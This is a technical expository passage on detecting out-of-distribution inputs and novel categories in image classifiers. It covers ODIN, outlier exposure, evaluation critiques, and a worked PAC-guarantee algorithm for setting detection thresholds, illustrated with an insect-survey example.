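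This also explains why methods that did well on tabular data struggled with deep networks. In the talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) reported a test with 80 known and 20 new categories from CIFAR-100. An Isolation Forest applied to the network's features had an AUROC of 51 percent, which is about chance, and the local outlier factor scored 44 percent. Both methods look for points at the outer edge of the data, but the features of the new images lay in the interior.

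Dietterich and Guyer then checked which features were responsible. They blurred the objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which people have outlined each object, and left the backgrounds sharp. A feature whose activation fell must have depended on the object. Across 857 images from seven new categories, features that signal something familiar accounted for nearly all the variation in novelty scores. In the image with the highest score, the top logit was about 7.5 points below its usual level, and missing familiar features accounted for 6.2 of those points.

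Weaker features may not lower a network's confidence. Suppose a network with three categories gives a leaf logits of 4, −2 and −2, and gives a real stonefly that could belong to either of two known genera logits of 8, 7 and −15. The leaf has the lower top logit, but its softmax score is 99.5 percent because its other two logits are far lower. The stonefly scores only 73 percent because its top two logits are close. The size of the top logit reflects the amount of familiar evidence, and the softmax loses part of that information.

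A simple remedy is to use the largest logit itself as the score. Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman had found that with a carefully trained classifier this matched more elaborate detectors. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that it would also beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest category's average, allowing for how the features vary together. The AUROCs, in percent, bear this out:

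| Test | Largest logit | Softmax score | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new categories | 88.3 | 87.8 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | 75.7 | 72.6 | 54.0 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 new | 81.4 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 new, easier | 81.8 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 new, harder | 73.2 | 71.8 | 51.5 |

The softmax score never performs more than about three points worse than the largest logit, so the information it loses matters less than the leaf example might suggest.

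They made two more predictions from the idea that detectors respond to missing features. The first was that hiding part of a known object should make it look new, and blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC on the PASCAL images from 67 percent to 54. The second was that training on extra labelled categories should help, because the network then learns a wider range of features. When they added 80 more CIFAR-100 categories to the 10 known ones, the AUROC on the 10 new categories rose from 76 percent to 89.

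The blurring experiment that traced the lost points to particular features is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it examines the mechanism directly. The predictions are less decisive, since almost any account of detection implies that hiding an object makes it harder to recognise and that richer features help. The detector that the hypothesis explains also did not work very well, at 67 percent on the PASCAL images.

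If the hypothesis is right, some failures follow from it. In the 2024 talk, Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings. All the elephant features are present, so the network recognises an elephant and the wings make no difference. A photograph of a known stonefly next to an unknown insect would be accepted as familiar for the same reason. New categories that closely resemble known ones also have most of the familiar features, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

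Dietterich and Guyer suspect that the limitation is inherent to learning from examples, and compare it to a 1970 experiment in which kittens that had seen only vertical lines were later virtually blind to horizontal ones. They suggest using some general method to find "interesting" regions of an image, then flagging any that activate too few known features.

### ODIN: reading the same network differently

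Two fixes from the period took opposite approaches. The first, ODIN, keeps the trained network as it is and changes how the user calculates the score. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, introduced it in 2017. ODIN has three steps.

1. Divide every logit by a constant *T*, called the temperature, before applying the softmax: p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + ... + exp(z_k/T)).
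2. Work out for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the top probability, and shift it by a tiny amount *ε* in that direction.
3. Run the altered image through the network, calculate the top probability at the same temperature, and flag the image if the result is at or below a threshold.

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. It never changes which category comes first for a given image, but it can change how two images rank against each other, as it does with the stonefly and the leaf:

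| Temperature | Known stonefly (8, 7, −15) | Leaf (4, −2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.60% | 33.47% |

At a temperature of 1, the stonefly's second-highest logit, for another genus, is close enough to its highest to lower its score, and the leaf looks more familiar. At 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on the top logit's average lead over the others, which is 12 for the stonefly and 6 for the leaf. Both scores are close to one third and differ only in the third decimal place, but a threshold between them still separates the images.

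Liang, Li and Srikant chose a temperature of 1,000, and found that raising it beyond about 100 made little difference. When a network's logits sum to roughly zero, as they do in this example, ranking images by the average lead gives the same order as ranking them by the largest logit. The first step of ODIN is then close to the score that Dietterich and Guyer favoured five years later.

The second step adapts the method behind adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. ODIN instead alters the image to make the network more sure of the answer it already gives. For a small *ε*, the logarithm of the top probability rises by about *ε* times the sum of the sizes of the pixel gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to each pixel. Liang, Li and Srikant found that these gradients tended to be larger for known images, so the change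 raises their scores more. Dietterich and Guyer did not see this in their experiments and write that the ODIN paper has no direct evidence for it. That criticism is too harsh, since the paper plots the gradients for CIFAR-10 and several datasets of unfamiliar images, but the effect may depend on the network.

ODIN did much better than the softmax baseline in the paper's own tests. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, the baseline missed 34.7 percent of images cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, while ODIN missed 4.3 percent. The results were weaker with CIFAR-100 as the known data. When the Tiny ImageNet images were shrunk instead of cropped, the baseline missed 82 percent and ODIN missed 57 percent. Both methods missed all the images of Gaussian noise, for which ODIN's AUROC was 40.5 percent, worse than chance. Hendrycks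 and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 88 percent on Gaussian noise with the softmax score alone, another sign of how much these figures depend on the network.

ODIN also needs examples of out-of-distribution images for tuning. Its inventors tried ten temperatures and 21 values of *ε*, and kept the pair that missed the fewest images from iSUN, a set of 8,925 scene photographs not used in the final tests. The choice of tuning set usually mattered little. The main exception was a set of cropped scenes. Tuning on it raised ODIN's miss rate on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images from 7.5 to 14.9 percent.

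### Outlier exposure: training on other people's data

The other repair changed the training. In December 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier on a large collection of unrelated images or texts so that it learns to be unsure about them. The loss that training minimises has two parts:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) + λ × average of H(p(x′))

The first average runs over ordinary training examples *x* with correct label *y*, and is the usual training loss. The second runs over the outliers *x′*. *H* is the cross-entropy between an even split and the network's *k* probabilities:

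H(p) = −(log p₁ + ... + log p_k) / k

The penalty *H* is smallest when all the categories are equally probable. With three categories, it is about 3.08 for an outlier assigned probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent, compared with 1.10 for an even split. The weight *λ* was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The outliers for the CIFAR networks and a classifier of house numbers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. Larger outlier photographs came from the full ImageNet, which has roughly 22,000 categories, and outlier text came from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues removed images that also appeared in CIFAR or the smaller version of ImageNet, and tested on other datasets. The table gives percentages averaged over the foreign test sets. The false alarm rates use a threshold that catches 95 percent of foreign images or 90 percent of foreign texts.

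| Trained on | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC after exposure | False alarms, softmax score | False alarms after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
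| Questions (TREC) | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

These gains are large for both images and text. After fine-tuning on pictures from the web, the house-number classifier also became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs, which suggests that it had learned something more general than what web pictures look like.

The methods require different amounts of information about unfamiliar inputs in advance, so their main results are hard to compare. One method in the table, by Kimin Lee and colleagues, uses a second network to generate artificial outliers near the boundaries between categories.

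| Method | Foreign examples for training | Foreign examples for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | None | None |
| ODIN | None | A separate set of scenes |
| Lee's generated outliers | Made by a second network | Samples from each test source |
| Outlier exposure | A large collection of real data | Separate validation sets, to choose λ |

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe ODIN as tailored to each source of anomalies, but the ODIN paper reports one setting for each known dataset, chosen on separate images. They are right that tuning on the test sources defeats the purpose, since nobody has samples of an unforeseen input.

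Outlier exposure is open to a milder version of the same objection. The training outliers and the test images came from different datasets, but 80 million pictures from the web probably include many of the things in the test sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment on how much similarity between training and test outliers matters. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans into the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. An insect laboratory that used random pictures from the web could expect better detection of leaves and litter, but would have less reason to expect better detection of a stonefly from a 55th genus.

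Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on familiar categories. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, then tested both under changed conditions. Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent, presumably because a network trained to give low-confidence predictions for unusual inputs also gives them for an unusual picture of a cat. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell as well, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen *λ* to make that effect negligible.

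Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026), which adapts detection to language models, points out that no large and varied collections exist for some kinds of data, such as the sounds used to detect defects in industrial machines.

### Two criticisms from 2018

By 2018 most papers tested a detector on one known dataset and one unfamiliar one. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argued that such tests make detectors look better than they are, especially when the designer uses the same unfamiliar dataset to set the threshold. In the extreme case, an ordinary classifier trained to tell CIFAR-10 from pictures of scenes would get a nearly perfect score without having learned anything about other unfamiliar images.

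Their alternative, OD-test, uses three datasets. To test the softmax score, for example, one trains a network on the known data, finds the threshold that best separates known images from a first foreign dataset, and measures how accurately that threshold separates known images from a second foreign dataset. Half the test images are foreign, so random guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Unlike AUROC, this measures whether a threshold chosen for one kind of foreign image still works for another.

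Shafaei and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments, testing each method on 308 combinations of three datasets. The methods included the softmax score, ODIN, OpenMax and several simple methods that compare an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data. On small, simple images, the simple methods did about as well as the elaborate ones. On larger, more realistic images, the accuracy of existing methods fell toward chance, and the researchers concluded that none was reliable in practice. Their study came out three months before outlier exposure, so it did not test that method. Its larger images also came from datasets with relatively few training examples, one with only 5,000, which may have made the results somewhat worse than they would be for a well-trained classifier.

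The second criticism concerned generative models. Classifiers learn only what separates the known categories, but a generative model learns the known data as a whole and can be used to flag inputs to which it assigns low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, reported that deep generative models can assign higher probability to images from other sources than to images from their own training source. Hendrycks and colleagues found this with a leading model trained on CIFAR-10, which gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. They reduced the problem by exposing the model to outliers.

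Researchers disagree about the cause. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to errors in the models' estimates. Li and colleagues think that even a perfect model would estimate the wrong quantity. The chance that an input *x* is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x | known), and a model of the known data gives only the denominator.

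They illustrate this with one measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for known inputs and on 2 for foreign ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data assigns lower probability to inputs further from 0. As a detector, it has an AUROC of only 85.5 percent, because it also flags known inputs that are unusually low. A badly wrong model, centred far below all the data, assigns lower probability to higher inputs and gets 92.1 percent. But choosing the wrong model requires knowing that foreign inputs are high rather than low.

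Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about which foreign inputs matter. For any detector, a source of foreign inputs could produce only inputs that the detector accepts as familiar.

### Where the softmax baseline stands now

Li and colleagues describe the softmax score as "still highly competitive", and write that similar simple scores tend to match the best results even on more demanding benchmarks. But the results are poor in absolute terms. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including recent designs, on images from several other datasets. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of the known images, the softmax score and closely related scores failed to flag more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar images on average.

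The title of their paper summarises their explanation. An OOD detector should tell whether an input comes from a different source. The softmax score instead measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and distance-based methods measure whether the features are unlike those seen in training. These quantities can come apart in both directions:

- Some known inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could have more than one correct label. The AUROC for telling these from foreign images was only about 60 percent.
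- Some foreign inputs are not ambiguous to the network. Images of striped textures got about the same confidence as known images, and detection was close to chance.
- Some foreign inputs have the same features as known ones. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95 percent accurate, but it had learned nothing that separates cats from dogs, because it never needed to. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7 percent.

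They doubt that better versions of these scores can solve the problem. Combining the two kinds of score helped on some datasets but not others. Ensembles flag inputs on which several networks disagree. With more training data, the networks agree more on foreign inputs as well as known ones, so detection can get worse as the classifier improves. The Oregon State team had seen something similar with random forests.

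The scores may still be useful, just as doctors measure temperature even though a fever is not the same thing as an infection. Their usefulness depends on how often they misclassify inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. Li and colleagues' strongest examples come from networks with two or three categories, where there is little reason to learn many features. They agree that training on more categories and more data usually improves detection.

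To estimate the limit for any detector that uses a network's features, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and foreign images, which no real detector could do. Even for DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on images from the internet, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on a difficult set of new categories. The best practical detector scored well below that. The classifier could only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, so its score is an estimate of the limit, not a strict bound. But its lead over the practical detectors shows that much of the useful information is already in the features, and that the detectors do not select the right ones.

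Dietterich was more hopeful in the 2024 talk. A network trained on nearly everything people have photographed should have features that can represent a new object, such as a one-wheeled electric skateboard, even if nobody has taught it the category. Those features would help with the dog that a network cannot distinguish from a cat. A detector would still have to pick out the relevant features without advance information about the new object.

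In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) described the work as complementary to Li and colleagues' paper and found a similar gap in other data. Across 19 tests with images, text and scanned documents, a simple classifier given labelled examples of known and foreign inputs separated the two with AUROCs of 87 to 100 percent, but no detector without such labels closed the gap.

Balachandran mainly discusses a mistake in how some tests are built. One test treated office memos as foreign documents although the network and the detector had both been trained on memos. The detector's AUROC was 32.6 percent, far below chance, because it correctly treated the memos as familiar. With memos removed from the training data, it was 91.1 percent. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets gave a warning for only one, which was difficult rather than faulty, so this mistake is probably uncommon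 in the usual benchmarks. A more widespread mistake is to include known objects in test sets that are supposed to be foreign, so that a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them. Balachandran cites 2023 work by Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, who found such objects in test sets for ImageNet, in some cases in more than half of the images.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a larger comparison, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks. The softmax score and similar methods were much worse at telling foreign images from known ones when the network had misclassified the known images. NNGuide and GRAM, which use the features in more detail, did almost equally well whether or not the network had classified the known images correctly, but were close to chance at finding its mistakes. A laboratory therefore still has good reason to use the softmax score to catch wrong answers, but it needs a second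 score to tell whether a specimen is foreign or merely blurred.

New categories from the same source, as with the stream insects, remain the hardest case. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, a setting that the widely used OpenOOD benchmark underrepresents. With the true positive rate fixed at 95 percent, one detector had a false positive rate of 1.1 percent on images from other domains, but 81.2 percent on held-out categories from the same domain, which share the camera and visual style of the training images. The paper calls this problem "largely unsolved".

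## How can a detection rate be guaranteed for categories nobody has labelled?

The detectors described so far produce scores, so someone has to choose a threshold without knowing how many aliens will fall below it. In July 2018, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm, Liu and colleagues presented an algorithm that sets the threshold so that a stated share of aliens, such as 95 percent, will raise an alarm. It needs no labelled aliens, but it needs an unlabelled sample that contains some aliens and a figure for how common they are. They describe this as the first such guarantee under similarly general conditions.

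### Why clean data control only false alarms

A laboratory can set its detector's false alarm rate using only insects from known categories. It scores some labelled specimens that it did not use to train the detector, and sets the threshold so that 10 percent of them score above it. About 10 percent of later insects from known categories will then raise false alarms, provided they come from the same source as the labelled specimens.

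Conformal prediction turns this into an exact guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses a clean dataset to limit an outlier detector's false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives each new input a p-value, which is roughly the share of held-out clean examples that look at least as strange. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is 5 percent or less keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

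None of this limits the number of missed aliens. Suppose the foreign objects in one stream are leaves and twigs, and 99 percent of them score above the laboratory's threshold. In another stream they are stoneflies from genera absent from the training data, and only 30 percent score above it. The clean sample is the same in both cases, so the laboratory cannot calculate its detection rate from that sample alone.

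In the extended journal version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) write that earlier research controlled only the false alarm rate, although missed alarms matter much more in safety-critical uses. In the insect survey, a false alarm wastes some of an expert's time, but a missed alien is counted as a known insect and nobody looks at it again. The difference is smaller for a car, because braking hard for a false alarm can also cause a crash.

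### The clean sample and the mixture sample

The method uses a clean sample, which contains only known categories, and an unlabelled mixture sample, which contains some aliens. The clean sample could be the labelled photographs of the 54 insect groups, and the mixture could be a few netfuls of unsorted specimens. The alien fraction, α, is the probability that a specimen in the mixture is an alien. We will assume for now that the laboratory knows α. Liu and colleagues suggest that scientists may have a reasonable estimate from experience, or could get one by inspecting some of the specimens.

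The specimens in each sample must be independent random draws. The known insects in the mixture must follow the same distribution as the clean sample, and the aliens must come from their own fixed distribution, so that future aliens resemble the ones in the mixture. The alien fraction may change later because the detection rate is measured only among aliens. A threshold that detects 95 percent of them does so whether they make up 10 or 30 percent of next year's specimens.

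### Finding the alien curve by subtraction

A cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of inputs that score at or below each value *x*. The CDF of the anomaly scores is *F₀* for nominals, *F_a* for aliens and *F_m* for the mixture. Only inputs that score above the threshold raise an alarm, so at the threshold *F_a* is the share of aliens missed and 1 − *F₀* is the false alarm rate.

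The mixture consists of nominals and aliens in known proportions, so its curve is a weighted average of the other two:

F_m(x) = (1 − α) F₀(x) + α F_a(x)

The laboratory can estimate *F_m* from the mixture and *F₀* from the clean sample. Rearranging gives the curve it cannot observe:

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α) F₀(x)) / α

Suppose α is 0.1, and that at some threshold *F₀* is 0.90 and *F_m* is 0.815. Then *F_a* is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.90) / 0.1, or 0.05. The threshold catches 95 percent of aliens with a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

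For example, a typical 1,000 specimens from the mixture contain 900 known insects and 100 aliens, and 815 of the 1,000 score at or below the threshold. Since 90 percent of known insects do so, 810 of the 815 should be known insects. The other 5 must be aliens, so the laboratory can estimate that it misses 5 percent of the aliens without identifying any of them.

The result depends on α. If α were 0.2, the same two readings would give (0.815 − 0.8 × 0.90) / 0.2 = 0.475, so the threshold would miss almost half the aliens.

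Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, had studied the same pair of samples with the opposite aim. They capped the false alarm rate and looked for the detector with the fewest misses under that cap, which does not require knowing α. For any input, the following relation holds, where density means how common such inputs are in each group:

mixture density / nominal density = (1 − α) + α × (alien density / nominal density)

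When the ratio on the right rises, so does the one on the left, so the inputs most over-represented in the mixture are also the most likely to be alien. A program that learns to tell the mixture from the clean sample therefore learns to tell aliens from nominals. This can produce a good detector, but working out what share of the aliens it misses requires α.

### The algorithm

In practice the laboratory has only samples, so it uses empirical CDFs, which are the observed shares and are written here with a hat. Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes a permitted miss rate *q*, such as 0.05, and has four steps.

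1. Compute the anomaly score of every specimen in both samples.
2. Compute the empirical CDFs *F̂₀* and *F̂_m*.
3. Calculate *F̂_a* = (*F̂_m* − (1 − α) *F̂₀*) / α.
4. Among all the observed scores, choose the largest at which *F̂_a* is at most *q*, and use it as the threshold.

Step 4 takes the largest such score because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. With α at 0.1, four of the candidates might look like this:

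| Candidate threshold | F̂₀ | F̂_m | F̂_a (aliens missed) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.815 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.856 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.903 | 0.30 | 3% |

For a *q* of 0.05, the algorithm chooses 0.55.

Dividing by α makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If *F̂_m* at 0.55 came out as 0.825 instead of 0.815, *F̂_a* would be 0.15 instead of 0.05, an error ten times as large. In the sample of 1,000, ten extra specimens below the threshold would all count as missed aliens, and there are only 100 aliens. Chance alone produces errors of this size, since the standard error of *F̂_m* with 1,000 specimens is about 0.012. An error of 0.01 in *F̂₀* changes *F̂_a* by 0.09.

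Sampling error can even make *F̂_a* negative, or make it fall as the threshold rises, neither of which is possible for a true CDF. Suppose *F̂_m* at 0.60 came out as 0.850 instead of 0.856. *F̂_a* would then be 0.04, and the algorithm would choose 0.60, where the detector really misses 10 percent of aliens. Because the rule selects the highest score that passes, it tends to select scores where sampling error has made the estimate too low, and the resulting threshold is too high. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the estimate with the closest curve that never falls. This caught more aliens in their tests but usually raised many more false alarms, and they kept the simpler rule.

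### Theorem 1

The theorem gives a sample size at which such errors are under control. Suppose the clean and mixture samples each contain *n* specimens, and

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a threshold with a detection rate of at least 1 − η, where η = *q* + ε.

In this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, ε is the extra share of aliens that the threshold may miss because the samples are finite, and 1 − δ is the minimum probability, over the random draw of samples, that the threshold meets this target. If δ is 0.05 and many laboratories each collected their own samples, about 95 percent of them or more would get a threshold that meets the target. Any laboratory whose threshold missed it would have no way of knowing.

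The paper mistakenly introduces η as the target detection rate, and Liu and colleagues repeat the mistake in the journal version. In the theorem, η is the share of aliens that the threshold may miss, so a target of 95 percent detection means an η of 0.05.

A laboratory with that target has to divide the 0.05 between *q* and ε. If ε is 0.02, *q* is 0.03, and the algorithm would choose the threshold 0.50 from the candidates above, which raises the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 20 percent. If ε is 0.01, *q* can rise to 0.04, which permits a higher threshold but requires samples four times as large.

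### The proof

The proof starts from a classical inequality. Draw *n* numbers independently from a distribution with CDF *F*, and plot the empirical curve *F̂* next to the true one. For any *t*, the largest vertical gap between the curves satisfies

P(largest gap > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version of this inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2 and that no smaller one works. With 1,000 specimens, for example, there is a 95 percent chance that the whole empirical curve lies within 4.3 percentage points of the true curve. Liu and colleagues assume that the scores have continuous distributions, but MIT's course notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012)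 state the inequality for any distribution.

It matters that the inequality covers the largest gap, because the algorithm chooses its threshold after looking at the data and tends to choose one where the estimate is too low by chance. A bound on the error at a single threshold fixed in advance would not cover a threshold chosen this way, but a bound on the error across the whole curve does.

The next task is to see how errors in the two observed curves affect the third. Subtracting the formula for *F_a* from the formula for *F̂_a* gives

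F̂_a − F_a = (1/α)(F̂_m − F_m) − ((1 − α)/α)(F̂₀ − F₀)

In the worst case the two errors push in the same direction. If neither observed curve is off by more than *t* anywhere, *F̂_a* is off by at most *t*/α + *t*(1 − α)/α, which equals *t*(2 − α)/α. To keep this within ε, each curve has to be accurate to within

t = εα / (2 − α)

If α is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, *t* is about 0.00105, so the laboratory needs to know both curves to within about a tenth of a percentage point at every threshold. The mixture then contributes at most 0.0105 to the error in *F̂_a*, and the clean sample at most 0.0095.

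Each sample may fail to be this accurate with probability 1 − √(1 − δ), which is about 2.5 percent when δ is 5 percent. Because the samples are independent, both are accurate with probability at least √(1 − δ) × √(1 − δ), or 1 − δ. Setting 2 exp(−2*nt*²) equal to 1 − √(1 − δ), substituting the value of *t* and solving for *n* gives the sample size in the theorem.

What remains is the step from the estimated miss rate to the true one. When both samples are accurate, *F̂_a* is within ε of *F_a* at every score, including the chosen threshold *τ̂*. The algorithm chose *τ̂* so that *F̂_a(τ̂)* is at most *q*. Therefore

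F_a(τ̂) ≤ F̂_a(τ̂) + ε ≤ q + ε

and *F_a(τ̂)* is the share of aliens that score too low to raise an alarm.

The argument requires slightly larger samples than necessary because it bounds errors in both directions. Only an *F̂_m* that is too low or an *F̂₀* that is too high can hide missed aliens and break the guarantee. Massart also proved a one-sided inequality with a constant of 1, which would reduce the sample sizes by about 16 percent when δ is 0.05. Reeve's *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) gives a version whose margin adapts to the distribution on each interval of scores. This version might reduce the sample sizes further, since empirical curves vary less near their ends than in the middle and a useful threshold often lies near the upper end of the nominal scores.

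### How many specimens?

For an ε of 0.02 and a δ of 0.05, the theorem requires the following numbers:

| α | Specimens in each sample | Aliens in the mixture (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.2 | 442,000 | 88,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 million | 197,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.3 million | 415,000 |
| 0.01 | 216 million | 2.2 million |

The number of specimens required grows roughly as 1/α². When aliens are ten times rarer, dividing by α magnifies errors ten times as much, and because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of *n*, the laboratory needs about a hundred times as many specimens to compensate. Ten times as many specimens would supply the same number of aliens, so the mixture must contain more aliens when they are rarer, as the last column shows.

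If the laboratory could label its aliens, it could estimate *F_a* directly, and by the same inequality about 4,600 of them would be enough at any α. At an α of 0.1, the mixture needs more than 40 times that number because it contains nine known insects for every alien, and random variation in how many known insects fall below the threshold makes it hard to estimate the small number of aliens that do.

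Raising the confidence level increases the required sample size comparatively little. Going from 95 percent to 99.9 percent less than doubles it, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

The formula also works in reverse. For a given *n*, the smallest ε that it allows is

ε = ((2 − α)/α) × √(ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) / (2n))

With 10,000 specimens in each sample and an α of 0.1, ε is about 0.28. A *q* of 0.05 then guarantees a detection rate of only 67 percent, and no choice of *q* can guarantee 95 percent. A 95 percent guarantee requires ε to be below 0.05, which takes more than 315,000 specimens per sample. If α is 0.5, 10,000 specimens bring ε down to 0.044, and a *q* of about 0.005 is then small enough to guarantee 95 percent.

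In their research agenda, Russell and colleagues objected that PAC bounds need prohibitively large samples. Two million photographs of each kind would certainly be too many for an insect laboratory to collect. But the theorem gives a sample size that is always enough, whatever the shape of the curves, so a particular laboratory may do well with far fewer.

Dividing the specimens unequally between the two samples helps only when aliens are common. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed total and the same failure probability in both samples, the best ratio of mixture to clean specimens is (1 − α)^(−2/3). At an α of 0.1, about 52 percent of the specimens should go to the mixture, and the gain over an equal split is negligible. At 0.5, the share is 61 percent, which reduces the total needed by about 4 percent. At 0.9, when the mixture is almost entirely aliens, the share is 82 percent.

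### When only an upper bound on α is available

A laboratory will rarely know α exactly, but Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound α′ can replace it if the detector is what they call admissible, meaning that *F₀(x)* is at least *F_m(x)* at every score *x*. Equivalently, the detection rate is at least as high as the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the ROC curve never falls below the diagonal.

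If the algorithm uses α′ instead of α, it estimates a different curve, *F_a′*. The two curves differ by

F_a′ − F_a = (α′ − α)(F₀ − F_m) / (αα′)

For an admissible detector, no factor on the right is negative when α′ is at least α, so the algorithm never underestimates the share of missed aliens. A threshold that keeps the estimate within *q* + ε therefore keeps the true share within that limit too. The theorem then holds with α′ in place of α in the sample size.

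In the worked example, suppose the laboratory uses an α′ of 0.12 although the true fraction is still 0.1. At the same threshold, the estimate becomes (0.815 − 0.88 × 0.90) / 0.12, or about 0.19. The detector still misses 5 percent of the aliens, but the algorithm estimates 19 percent and has to choose a lower threshold. Some known insects that the old threshold accepted will then raise false alarms.

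The increase in false alarms can be very large. In effect, the algorithm treats 12 percent of the mixture as aliens: the 10 percent that are real aliens and another 2 percent that are known insects. To catch 95 percent of this group, it can miss only 5 percent of it. Known insects make up a sixth of the group, so at most 30 percent of them can score at or below the threshold, even if the detector misses no real aliens. Apart from sampling error, the false alarm rate is therefore at least 70 percent, even for a perfect detector that scores every alien above every known insect. In this example, that minimum disappears only when α′ is about 0.105 or lower.

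Setting α′ too low is dangerous. With α′ = 0.08, the estimate at the same threshold is −0.16, so the algorithm would raise the threshold further and the detector would miss more than 5 percent of the aliens.

A loose upper bound also reduces the sample size that the theorem requires. An α′ of 0.12 lowers it from 1.97 million to 1.34 million. An α′ of 1, which is always a valid bound, requires only about 5,500 specimens. The estimated alien curve is then the same as the mixture curve. With a *q* of 0.03, the algorithm meets the guarantee by setting a threshold that raises an alarm on about 97 percent of the mixture, which makes the detector useless.

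Liu and colleagues are somewhat optimistic in expecting most reasonable detectors to be admissible. They say there is little hope otherwise, because the scores would carry no signal. A detector with an AUROC below 50 percent cannot be admissible, and even the local outlier factor, a respectable method, fell below that in Dietterich's test on a deep network. A detector with a high AUROC is also inadmissible if its ROC curve dips below the diagonal anywhere. Detector B in the insect table at the start is an example, because its highest score went to a damaged known stonefly, although ten specimens are too few to rule out chance.

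A similar condition determines whether the detection guarantee holds when the clean sample contains a few aliens. Suppose 1 percent of the sample is aliens that the experts mislabelled. In the worked example, the laboratory would measure *F₀* as 0.8915 instead of 0.90 and estimate a miss rate of about 13 percent instead of 5. If the detector is admissible, this error lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms, but the guarantee still holds.

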